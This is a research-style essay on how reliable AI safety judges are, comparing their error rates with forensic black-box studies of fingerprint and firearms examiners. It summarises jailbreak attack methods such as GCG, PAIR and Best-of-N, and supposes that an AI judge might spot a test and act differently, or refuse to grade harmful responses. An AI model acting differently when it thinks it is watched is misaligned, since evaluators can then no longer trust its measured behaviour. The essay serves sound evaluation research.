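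Some verdicts are wrong under any sensible definition of harm or truth. One judge flagged responses that contained only a technical marker for an unknown word or the end of a text. Evaluators can count mistakes like these before they settle the harder cases, so some measurements of error are meaningful even without a complete definition.

### When more than one verdict is reasonable

A rater can find two verdicts reasonable even after reading the rubric carefully. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to missing context or an incomplete definition. Many studies still make raters choose one answer, which hides their uncertainty.

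Suppose 60 of 100 raters call a comment toxic and 40 call it harmless. All of them may have been sure. Or 20 may have been sure it was toxic while the other 80 found both answers reasonable and split evenly, in which case all 100 considered "toxic" an acceptable answer. Guerdan and colleagues proved that ratings with one answer per rater cannot distinguish these cases unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer seems reasonable.

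The researchers propose asking raters for a "response set" of every answer that could reasonably apply. They compared this with asking for a single answer on 11 existing rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency, with nine commercial models as judges. The judges answered both ways, but the existing human ratings were all single choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets by varying the chance that a rater who had picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They used different measures of agreement to select the best judge according to each, then checked how well the selected judges matched the simulated human ratings when filtering content or estimating how common a property was.

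Judges selected on single choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected on response sets. In the toxicity task of an earlier version of the study, which compared eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single choices and Mistral Small ranked second from last. On response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. But the rankings did not reverse on every task, and the best single-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets when few raters would have accepted both answers. The practical effect depends on how often real raters would accept both, which the study had to assume.

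Guerdan and colleagues' simplest recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Evaluators who already have single-choice labels can collect both a single choice and a response set (every answer the rater finds reasonable) for a small extra sample. In the experiments, 100 of these paired ratings were enough to select judges almost as well as full response sets did. People who use the judge can then decide how to treat unclear cases, for example by blocking them in a content filter.

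Evaluators could use the same labels to show how much an error rate depends on the unclear cases. Suppose 60 responses are clearly harmful, 100 are clearly harmless and 40 could reasonably be either. The judge flags 54 of the harmful responses, 10 of the harmless ones and 30 of the unclear ones. If the unclear responses count as harmful, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 16%. If they count as harmless, the rates are 29% and 10%. Leaving them out gives 10% for both, which hides this dependence.

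### Applying a written rule

Harm often lacks the kind of known answer that forensic tests have, but a judge can still make mistakes if its task is to apply a fixed rule. The offside rule in football is a human invention, but a referee can still misapply it. Where a regulation or company policy governs the target model's behaviour, Chouldechova and colleagues allow the oracle to be an expert who decides whether a response breaks the written policy.

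*MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, uses rubrics made up of factual checks, such as whether a calculated value is within a set tolerance. Human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time and with the AI judge 96.2% of the time. The judge passed 7.1% of the items that people failed and failed 2.1% of the items that people passed. Because the human labels are so consistent, nearly all of these disagreements are probably the judge's errors. The raters for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* agreed on only 73% of claims, so the judge's disagreements with them are much harder to interpret.

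Rules that are easy to apply may leave out a lot of harm. If a rule covers only responses that name a listed chemical, raters will almost always agree, but a recipe that uses a brand name will pass. Evaluators can test how often the judge misapplies the rule, but they have to argue separately that the rule captures the harm they care about.

Some findings need neither a rule nor an error rate. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for attacks that aim to discover a model's unknown weaknesses rather than measure how common they are. If a model produces a working recipe for a nerve agent, an expert can confirm that it works, and that one response is evidence of a problem.

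Evaluators who report an error rate should name the version of the policy they used to measure it. If a company changes its policy to allow detailed descriptions of drug-making in fiction, some of the old reference labels become wrong, even though the judge and the responses are the same. Experts would have to relabel the affected responses before anyone could calculate the judge's error rate under the new policy.

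## Do black-box studies give error rates that can be trusted?

Forensic researchers can avoid the problem of definition because they know the source of any fingerprints or bullets they produce themselves. Studies of fingerprint and firearms examiners are therefore a good way to check the claim that tests with known answers produce reliable error rates. Fingerprint examiners have mostly done well in these studies. Firearms examiners appear to have done nearly as well, but statisticians dispute those results, partly for reasons that also apply to AI judges.

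### The fingerprint studies

In 2004, the FBI wrongly arrested Brandon Mayfield after matching his fingerprint to one linked to the Madrid train bombings. An internal review recommended black-box testing, and in 2011 the FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, published a study that a court cited almost immediately. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) describes the design. Each of 169 examiners compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair contained a print of the kind people leave at crime scenes and a cleaner print from a known finger. Examiners could answer "identification" (same finger), "exclusion" (different fingers) or "inconclusive", or reject the first print as unusable. Some prints had no match in the set, so examiners could not find the answers by elimination, and the researchers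 deliberately included difficult pairs.

The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of them made that mistake at least once.

Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, found a much higher rate of false identifications. They had 109 examiners compare 80 prints with those of known people, and measured a false positive rate of 3.0% and a false negative rate of 7.5%. They suspected that many of the 42 false identifications were clerical errors but could not be certain. None of the false identifications occurred on the hardest comparisons, where examiners gave more inconclusive answers.

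PCAST's rules for reporting error rates to juries give higher rates, up to 1 in 306 for the FBI study and up to 1 in 18 for the Miami-Dade study. The rules exclude inconclusive answers, which cuts the FBI study's 4,083 comparisons to about 3,600 and raises its error rate from 1 in 680 to about 1 in 600. They also use the upper end of the confidence interval, which roughly doubles the rate because there were only six errors. For Miami-Dade, excluding inconclusive answers raises the rate from 3.0% to 4.2%, and using the upper end of the interval raises it to about 5.5%.

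A newer study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), tested whether larger fingerprint databases had increased the risk of false identifications, since searching more prints can return more similar-looking prints from the wrong person. It used prints from searches of the FBI's current system. Each of the 156 examiners was assigned 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs, as To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. In 14,224 responses, the examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs as matches and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that false identifications had become more common.

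One participant made most of the false identifications, so the average rate of 0.2% doesn't describe that person or the rest of the group. The published percentages imply about 23 false identifications (rounding allows 18 to 28), so this person must have wrongly identified at least 10 of roughly 80 non-matching pairs, or more than 12%. The combined rate for everyone else was about 0.1% at most.

The National Institute of Justice's article describes the 0.1% false positive rate from 2011 as one mistake in every 1,000 identifications, which confuses the share of non-matching pairs that examiners misidentify with the share of identifications that are wrong. In the newer study, examiners misidentified about 1 non-matching pair in 500, but roughly 1 in 80 of their identifications was wrong (23 false and about 1,770 correct).

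### Whether a second examiner repeats the mistake

Verification by a second examiner helps only if two people rarely make the same error.

| Study | Examiners | False positive rate | False negative rate | False identifications repeated by another examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis (2011) | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% | none of 6 |
| Pacheco and colleagues | 109 | 3.0% | 7.5% | none of the 17 sent for an unbiased check |
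| Hicklin and colleagues | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% | none |

The 2011 evidence is stronger than the "none of 6" figure alone, because other examiners compared those six pairs 143 times without a false identification. But in Miami-Dade, at least one false identification recurred when examiners saw earlier conclusions before giving their own, so the protection depends on the second examiner working independently.

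False exclusions recur more often. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the original participants about seven months later. Each examiner received 25 pairs they had seen before, without being told. The examiners repeated 68 of 226 false exclusions (30%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated about 19%. The corresponding figure in Hicklin and colleagues' study was 15%.

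None of the four false identifications in the retests recurred, but with so few cases, the true repeat rate could be as high as 53% by the rule for tests without errors. Pacheco and colleagues report that when examiners were given cases in which they had made a false identification, they repeated about 31% of those errors. An independent check by a second examiner therefore seems to be a better safeguard than asking the same examiner twice.

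Most changed answers in the retest were between a definite answer and "inconclusive", and they were concentrated on particular pairs. Examiners repeated 92% of the identifications they had rated easy or medium but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. Ulery and colleagues attributed much of this to borderline prints, where an examiner has to turn a gradual difference in quality into a definite answer.

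### How to count "inconclusive"

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. In the FBI's main study of these examiners, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 volunteers made 8,640 comparisons. The false positive rate was below 1%, which looks close to the fingerprint results, but examiners reached no conclusion for about two-thirds of the non-matching bullets.

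A commercial proficiency test from 2023 shows how much those answers can matter. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, analysed the results. Examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun, which had fired none of them. One bullet was an easy exclusion because it came from a different type of gun. On the other three, examiners gave 161 false identifications, 272 correct exclusions and 407 inconclusive answers. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a false positive rate:

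- If "inconclusive" counts as correct, the rate is 161 / 840, or 19%.
- If inconclusive answers are left out, it is 161 / 433, or 37%. (Scurich and Albright write 35%, but their counts give 37%.)
- If "inconclusive" counts as wrong, it is 568 / 840, or 68%.

Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, made the same comparison for the 2011 fingerprint study and the bullets in the FBI's firearms study:

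| Error rate | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, false positives | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, false negatives | 7.5% | 14.2% | 55% |
| Bullets, false positives | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, false negatives | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25% |

The bullet figures cover only examiners who made at least one exclusion based on fine marks rather than obvious differences between types of gun. Some laboratories do not allow such exclusions unless the examiner has the gun. For the examiners who made none, the false positive rate is 0.4% if inconclusive answers count as correct and 100% if they are left out, because the few false identifications are then the only answers left. PCAST's rule of leaving out inconclusive answers can therefore give an absurd result when a policy prevents examiners from giving the right answer.

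Some forensic scientists argue that "inconclusive" is never an error because it makes no claim about the source. The statistician Maria Cuellar compares it to a student writing "inconclusive" in an exam, which shows that the student doesn't know the answer. Neither view accounts for the quality of the evidence. "Inconclusive" may be the best possible answer for a badly smudged print, but for a clear one it may show poor skill or excessive caution. Scoring by consensus doesn't settle whether "inconclusive" is an error either. The 2023 test accepted it as correct because it was the most common response, although every bullet had a known answer.

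Luby and Kadane divide responsibility for inconclusive answers between examiners and test items by calculating how much the share of such answers varies across each. The variation comes from examiners if a few of them answer "inconclusive" to everything, and from items if everyone gives that answer to the same few. Luby and Kadane treat the examiners' share of the total variation as the proportion of inconclusive answers that are potential errors. For non-matching pairs, this proportion was about 16% for fingerprints and 74% for bullets. Applying it to the rates in the table gives false positive rates of roughly 3% for fingerprints and 43% for bullets. The method is only a rough guide, since it can't detect excessive caution that all examiners share, but it distinguishes two studies whose headline rates look similar.

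An inconclusive answer can also be evidence of whether a pair matches. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found that definite answers were rarely wrong and that inconclusive ones were more common when the cartridge cases came from different guns. Luby and Kadane's bullet data show the same pattern, but in the fingerprint study examiners were 2.2 times as likely to reach no conclusion on a matching pair as on a non-matching one. Leaving out inconclusive answers may therefore remove more matching pairs than non-matching ones, or the reverse.

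### Volunteers, missing answers and easy tests

The most sweeping criticism comes from *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), in which Cuellar and other statisticians reviewed 28 validation studies. They concluded that all 28 had flaws serious enough to make them invalid as proof that the method works, and that the error rates remain unknown, both for the profession and for individual examiners. They do not claim that examiners are usually wrong.

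One flaw is the choice of participants. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that the examiners in these studies do not represent the profession, and that the published error rates do not account for this or for the large number of missing answers. The FBI's firearms study acknowledges that its volunteers were a convenience sample, but says there is no evidence that volunteers perform better than their colleagues. That is a fair answer to anyone who claims to know that the rate is too low, but it doesn't show that the rate is right. One unusual participant was enough to change the result of Hicklin and colleagues' study.

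Missing answers create a similar uncertainty. If all 156 examiners in that study had finished, they would have made about 12,480 comparisons of non-matching pairs, but the data contain 11,394. If only about 2% of the missing 1,086 had been false identifications, the total number of false identifications would double. The error rate among the missing comparisons may well have been no higher than among the rest, since participants could not skip difficult pairs, but the low published rate depends partly on that assumption.

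The difficulty of the test matters even more. Firearms examiners usually make errors on 1% or less of the same company's proficiency tests, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. The 2023 test was unusually hard, and 22% of the examiners made at least one false identification. Some had assumed that at least one bullet must match. The bullets also varied from kit to kit, so examiners taking the same test could receive different evidence. Neither 1% nor 19% is the error rate in casework unless the test had the same mix of easy and difficult comparisons as casework.

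Some of the critics think firearms comparison can still work. In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence*, Alicia Carriquiry, another statistician, says that good microscopes and suitable statistical methods give good results, and that the problem is examiners' subjective judgment.

### Tests disguised as real cases

PCAST's warning that people perform differently when tested may apply to these studies. In a survey by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), firearms examiners said they answered "inconclusive" in about 20% of casework. In black-box studies, the share has exceeded 50%. The studies may contain harder comparisons than casework does, but examiners could also be avoiding definite answers that might count against them.

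The Houston Forensic Science Center has tried to separate these explanations by slipping mock cases into its examiners' normal work. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports the first 51 cases, which 11 examiners handled between 2015 and 2021. The examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions. They answered "inconclusive" on 31% of the matching pairs and 74% of the non-matching ones. The laboratory deliberately chose difficult evidence, so these shares may be higher than in its real casework.

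The absence of errors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 106 of the 143 comparisons of non-matching items were inconclusive, leaving only 37 definite answers. Even if those 37 were independent, the true false positive rate among definite answers could be nearly 8%. Many came from the same case, so the uncertainty is greater. Two examiners had to agree on each result, and the second could normally see the first one's conclusion, so the study tested the laboratory's whole procedure more than it tested individual examiners.

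Examiners sometimes recognised the disguised tests. One did so because the gun smelled too old for the case. The laboratory encouraged such guesses by giving a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and charging a dollar for a wrong suspicion. A 2025 paper by Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, compared examiners who had recognised a test with those who had not. According to Undark, examiners who knew were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive".

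If that result holds, black-box studies may miss errors that examiners would make in casework, where they are more willing to commit to a conclusion. The data don't support the stronger claim by Itiel Dror, who studies cognitive bias, that they refute the validity of black-box studies as conducted so far. Only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests of each kind of evidence, and they were not randomly assigned to do so. A mock case that looks odd enough to arouse suspicion may also be harder to decide.

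Other researchers have objected too. Max Guyll, a psychologist, told Undark that several issues prevent firm conclusions, and the forensic scientist Todd Weller said that comparing one laboratory's tests with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". Stout himself cautioned that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 firearms examiners in the country. The editor of the journal that published the paper said it had begun an investigation after receiving complaints, which was still open in March 2026. The journal does not appear to have announced an outcome since, and until it does, the 43.5% is best treated as provisional.

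### Refusals, single judges and recognised tests

An AI judge gives an inconclusive answer when it declines to grade a response, says it is unsure, or returns text that the evaluators' software cannot read as a verdict. Suppose it receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses:

| | Flagged | Passed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmless responses | 10 | 88 | 2 |

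The false negative rate is 10% if a missing verdict counts as correct, 12.5% if the evaluators leave it out and 30% if it counts as wrong. The rate in practice depends on how the evaluation software records missing verdicts. It is 30% if the software records them as "safe" and 10% if it records them as "harmful", but recording them as "harmful" also raises the false positive rate to 12%. Evaluators should therefore calculate error rates under the rule the software will apply in the real evaluation.

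Dropping the missing verdicts can also distort the result even if the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge refuses to grade 20% of harmful responses but only 2% of harmless ones, dropping the refusals from a sample of 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, leaves 80 harmful responses out of 962. The true harm rate in the remaining sample is then 8.3% instead of 10%. A judge trained to avoid dangerous material could plausibly show this pattern. Luby and Kadane's reasoning suggests giving the same responses to several judges as a check. If only one judge refuses, the problem probably lies with that judge and not with the response.

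AI evaluations also often use fewer examiners. A fingerprint study averages results over many people, and a laboratory divides its cases among several, but an AI evaluation often sends every output to one judge. If that judge resembles the participant who misidentified more than 12% of non-matching pairs, there are no more accurate judges to bring down the overall error rate, and running the same judge again may only repeat its errors.

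A judge might also recognise that it is being tested, for example from a well-known benchmark question or from responses in the style of an outdated model. The Houston results cannot show whether this would make a judge more cautious, more accurate or neither. Evaluators can measure the effect by giving the judge the same labelled responses twice, once as an obvious test and once among ordinary outputs, and comparing its errors and refusals. This design avoids the main weakness of the Houston comparison, because the responses are identical and any consistent difference must come from the setting.

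Evaluators also need to check that test items pass as ordinary work. Houston used gift cards to do this. For an AI judge, evaluators could ask a separate model to pick the labelled outputs out of a mixed batch. If that model does better than chance, the judge may also be able to tell them apart.

### What would settle the question

For firearms examiners, the most useful evidence would come from blind tests in many laboratories, using cases as varied as real casework and a predetermined rule for inconclusive answers. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that Houston's blind-testing programme, which covers six forensic disciplines, is on track to supply the error rates that courts need.

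At Houston's pace, one laboratory would need more than 40 years to show that fewer than 1% of definite answers on non-matching items are false identifications. Houston obtained 37 such answers in five and a half years, and the laboratory would need about 299 without an error. Thirty laboratories could do it in about 18 months, but according to Carriquiry, federal funders cancelled grants for this type of research in 2024.

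Evaluators could give an AI judge both open and hidden tests within a single evaluation, using several hundred harmful outputs and several hundred harmless ones. If the error rates were close, the open test would be a reasonable guide to how that judge performs on similar outputs. If they differed, the evaluators should use the hidden test's rates.

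## Does an error rate carry over to new models and prompts?

Even a well-hidden test measures a judge only on the outputs in the test, but evaluators then use the judge on other target models, requests and attacks. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. PCAST had the same concern about DNA software, which it accepted only for the kinds of mixture that studies had covered. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that a shift can change a judge's error rates considerably, although the best-known study makes judges look worse overall than its data support.

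### The same answers in a different style

Eiras and colleagues tested one kind of shift by changing only the style of the responses. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks that includes a human-labelled set for comparing judges. A language model, Mistral Nemo, rewrote each response in three styles (a bullet-point list, formal news and a literary story) and was told to keep the meaning and the keywords. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the old ones on 99% to 100% of the responses. A judge that recognised harm as well as people did should therefore have kept nearly all its verdicts.

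| Judge | Missed harm, original | Bullet points | News | Story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The largest change was in the HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 trained to recognise successful attacks. It missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were written as stories, a rise of 24 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise, whichever individual verdicts changed. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is less certain, because with only 50 harmful responses, a change of that size could be due to chance.

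If an attack draws harmful answers to 80% of requests, then at the error rates in the table, the HarmBench classifier would give a success rate of 75% for answers in the original style and 54% for the same answers written as stories. A developer could therefore think a model is safer than it is because of the style it writes in.

No simple adjustment for style would fix this. Three of the four judges were less likely to flag stories, harmful or not, but Llama Guard 3 raised more false alarms on them. Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges.

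### The coin-flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* simultaneously looked for shifts in the target model, the attack and the subject of the request. The auditors randomly drew 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and gave them to four target models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. They left out commercial models, partly because companies kept suspending accounts that submitted harmful text for judging.

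The researchers used five methods of attack. The simplest was to make the request directly, many times. GCG and GCG-REINFORCE search for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes the target model comply. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second AI model keeps rewriting the request in response to feedback. Best-of-N sends thousands of altered copies of the request.

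StrongREJECT's grader then scored every response, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. They rated each from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Because the ratings measured compliance rather than usefulness, malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful, as could a partial answer full of caveats.

The auditors labelled 2,370 responses themselves. Workers hired through Labelbox, a data-labelling company, labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The auditors reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with the workers on 95% of them about whether the response was harmful. The total is 6,642 labelled responses, which matches the ICML 2026 abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The preprint once gives 6,442, evidently by mistake.

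For the main comparison, the auditors kept equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pairing of target model and attack. That left 2,746 responses, on which guessing would be right half the time. Four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) had an average accuracy of 57% according to the preprint's text and 53% according to one of its captions.

Accuracy depended on the combination of target model and attack. When the auditors asked for harmful content directly, the HarmBench classifier judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses correctly and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's. Direct requests produced some of the hardest responses to judge from Llama but not from Gemma, so an evaluator would need to know the target model to correct for the attack's effect on accuracy. However, the balanced set averages only about 137 responses per combination, and a 13-point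 gap between samples of that size is barely larger than chance would explain.

Changing the cut-off score would not have made the judges reliable. The auditors checked this with the AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a perfect judge has an AUROC of 1 and a judge that guesses has 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 0.64 for GCG.

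These errors changed how successful the attacks appeared. On Gemma 3 1B, several attacks' success rates fell substantially when multiplied by the judge's precision. Human ratings of harmfulness also showed no clear rise as the attacks ran longer. However, StrongREJECT's grader had already removed most refusals from every stage, including the beginning, which weakens this finding.

A panel of judges did no better. If p is the share of judges that flag a response, the auditors measured the panel's agreement as:

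agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Scores range from 0 for an evenly split panel to 1 for a unanimous one, and a three-to-one vote scores only 0.19. On several requests, the panel was nearly unanimous but consistently wrong. The judges' average scores also did not correlate clearly with the human ratings.

The auditors released two datasets. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the judges graded correctly. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges did best, where their average accuracy rises to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the requests were chosen using the judges' results. If all 100 requests were equally hard and had about 27 responses each, choosing the best 41 this way would still add roughly 4 to 9 points. Grading fresh responses to the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real.

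### What the coin-flip figure describes

The preprint says that judges perform "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in adversarial safety evaluations. That is accurate for the 2,746 responses in the balanced set, but the selection is unusual. In most attacks, the target model refuses and the attack fails, and human labellers never saw these easy cases. One judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the set as harmful, so other judges with similar weaknesses were likely to get them wrong too.

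Suppose an attack produces 10,000 outputs and StrongREJECT's grader flags 780 of them. A second judge is right on 98% of the unflagged outputs but only 50% of the flagged ones. Its overall accuracy is still 94%.

That figure is no reason to trust the judge, though. At the audit's precision of 22%, about 170 of the 780 are harmful. If the other 9,220 outputs are all harmless and the judge does equally badly on both kinds of flagged output, it will catch 85 harmful outputs, raise 489 false alarms, and report a harm rate of 5.7% instead of the true 1.7%. Only 15% of its positive verdicts will be correct. The auditors' warning about inflated attack success therefore still holds, but their headline claim overstates how often judges err across all outputs.

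Labelling only flagged outputs also leaves no way to count the harmful outputs a judge missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias. If only patients who test positive get the follow-up examination, nobody learns how many sick patients tested negative. In the example, the 9,220 unflagged outputs might contain no harmful ones or 200. StrongREJECT's grader would have missed nothing in the first case and more than half of the harmful outputs in the second, but the audit's labels would be the same. Nor can those labels be used to calculate a false negative rate for the other four judges, because they may also miss the harmful outputs that the grader missed.

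The HarmBench classifier appears in three of these studies, and its results differ widely:

| Responses graded | Accuracy | Missed harm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own validation set, 596 responses | 90% | 3% | 16% |
| JailbreakBench, original style, 100 responses | 83% | 12% | 22% |
| The same 100 responses as stories | 75% | 36% | 14% |
| Flagged responses from Gemma 3 27B, direct requests | 58% | not reported | not reported |
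| Flagged responses from Llama 3.1 8B, direct requests | 45% | not reported | not reported |

The top row comes from *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, which reports a precision of 83.5% and a sensitivity of 97.4%; the false positive rate is calculated from those figures and the counts. The fall from 83% to 75% is the table's clearest evidence of a shift, because only the style changed. The much larger drop to 45% combines the effects of a shift, the selection of hard cases and a different rule for labelling harm, and the published data do not separate them.

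### Frontier models as judges

All four judges in the audit were specialised safety models, and the HarmBench classifier was built on Llama 2, released in 2023. Studies published in 2026 have tested much stronger general models and found mixed results.

Some judges have agreed closely with human labels across different datasets or languages. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano as a judge on two large collections of human-labelled responses. The judge's agreement with the labels was 92% on 16,422 responses in one and 93% on 11,708 in the other, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.77. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of languages. Its kappa with a human annotator was 0.86 on 185 responses, and its reliability was stable across the three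 forms, which is direct evidence that a judge can stay accurate when the language changes.

Other tests show that strong models still raise many false alarms on unfamiliar material. *AICompanionBench* (2026) measured how often 20 judge models wrongly found harm in conversations between people and AI companions. The false alarm rate on harmless conversations was 26% for GPT-5.4, 23% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 90% for Mistral Medium 3. Choosing Opus over Sonnet because it was the larger model would have more than doubled an evaluator's false alarms.

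Newer models don't always do better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges on 200 human-labelled responses, using the same rubric. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the three general models, agreed with the human labels on 93% of the responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 82%. A judge's rank on one task also doesn't reliably predict its rank on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that some models' ranks differed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

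A judge's average agreement with human labels can hide differences between target models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test of national-security risks, compared judges with human labels on responses from five target models. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 all had kappas between 0.70 and 0.73, though these may not cover the same cases, because coverage ranged from 77% of the items for Claude Opus 4.5 to 98% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each kappa also pools the five target models, so a judge that was excellent on GPT-5's responses and poor on another model's could get the same score. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message attacks, two recent safety judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% in the attack success they reported for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B, which is a reason to look at each target model separately.

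*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the coin-flip audit's selection problem by labelling every response, whether or not a judge had flagged it. Four recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, answered 538 risky questions and 8,877 disguised versions of them. On the disguised questions, none of the seven judges had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms. All seven missed more harm under two disguises based on acrostics, where the first characters of the lines spell out a message. Most of the reference labels came from agreement among several AI models, and three experts checked only a sample, so errors that the labelling models shared with the judges would not show up.

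### Some errors do carry over

A judge's errors don't always change with the target model. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 attack prompts to three target models and had several judges sort each response into one of four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the reference. The table shows how often other judges also chose "compliance" when Gemini did:

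| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B (152 responses) | Gemma 3 12B (128) | Phi-4-mini (41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 33% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 93% | 98% |

Each judge performed about equally well on all three target models. The small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Llama 3.1 8B found no compliant answers among Gemma's 900 responses, yet it agreed with Gemini on 78% of them because refusals were so common. Anyone who found this failure on one target model could have predicted it on the others.

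The type of attack made more difference. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 110 of Qwen2.5's 900 responses as compliant, so it could detect harm. But of the 26 responses to fictional framing that Gemini labelled compliant, Llama labelled only two that way. Bin Safi suggests that judges confuse the framing with the content, since the rubric listed retreat into fiction as a sign of evasion. If so, a sensitivity measured mostly on direct requests would be much too high for an attack that asks for a story, even if the target model stayed the same.

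These figures measure agreement with another judge, and Gemini may miss harm too. Human annotators labelled about 90 to 100 responses from each of two target models, including many that Gemini had not called compliant. After weighting to match the full set, the human labels gave compliance rates of 27% for Qwen2.5 and 28% for Gemma, while Gemini's labels for the same responses gave 17% and 15%. These estimates are rough because the weighted samples are only as informative as random samples of 59 and 33 responses. Claude Opus 5's figures for the full sets, 22% and 20%, were closer to the human ones. In this study, a capable judge understated harm, which is the opposite of the error the coin-flip audit could detect.

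### Better target models and harder mistakes

The most rigorous evidence that errors depend on the target model comes from coding, where software tests can show whether a judge is right. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 published versions of a coding agent, an AI system that repairs faults in real software. Three judges read the agents' repairs to 250 problems and decided whether each would work, and the software's tests showed which ones did.

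All three judges made different errors on different versions, even after Li controlled for the problem and whether the repair worked. The study compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions with each judge, for 60 comparisons in total. In 32 of them, the change in the judge's errors detectably affected the apparent difference between the versions. In eight comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone showed a clear improvement that the software tests could not establish.

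The judges passed more broken repairs from more capable agents. A follow-up on the same problems found the same pattern with eight agent versions built on another system, OpenHands. The rank correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' rate of missed failures was 0.94. This may be because a strong agent's failures look more like successes. A weak agent may edit the wrong file, while a strong one may write a repair that fails only in one unusual case.

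Medical tests have a similar problem. Li cites a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein among the classic work showing that a test's sensitivity and specificity do not transfer between groups of patients. A test that reliably detects advanced disease may miss many early cases, so its sensitivity will drop in a clinic where most patients come early. Faulty code differs from harmful content, but safety evaluations may face a similar risk. If newer target models give fewer blatantly harmful answers and more borderline ones, a judge tested on old models will miss a larger share of the harm that remains.

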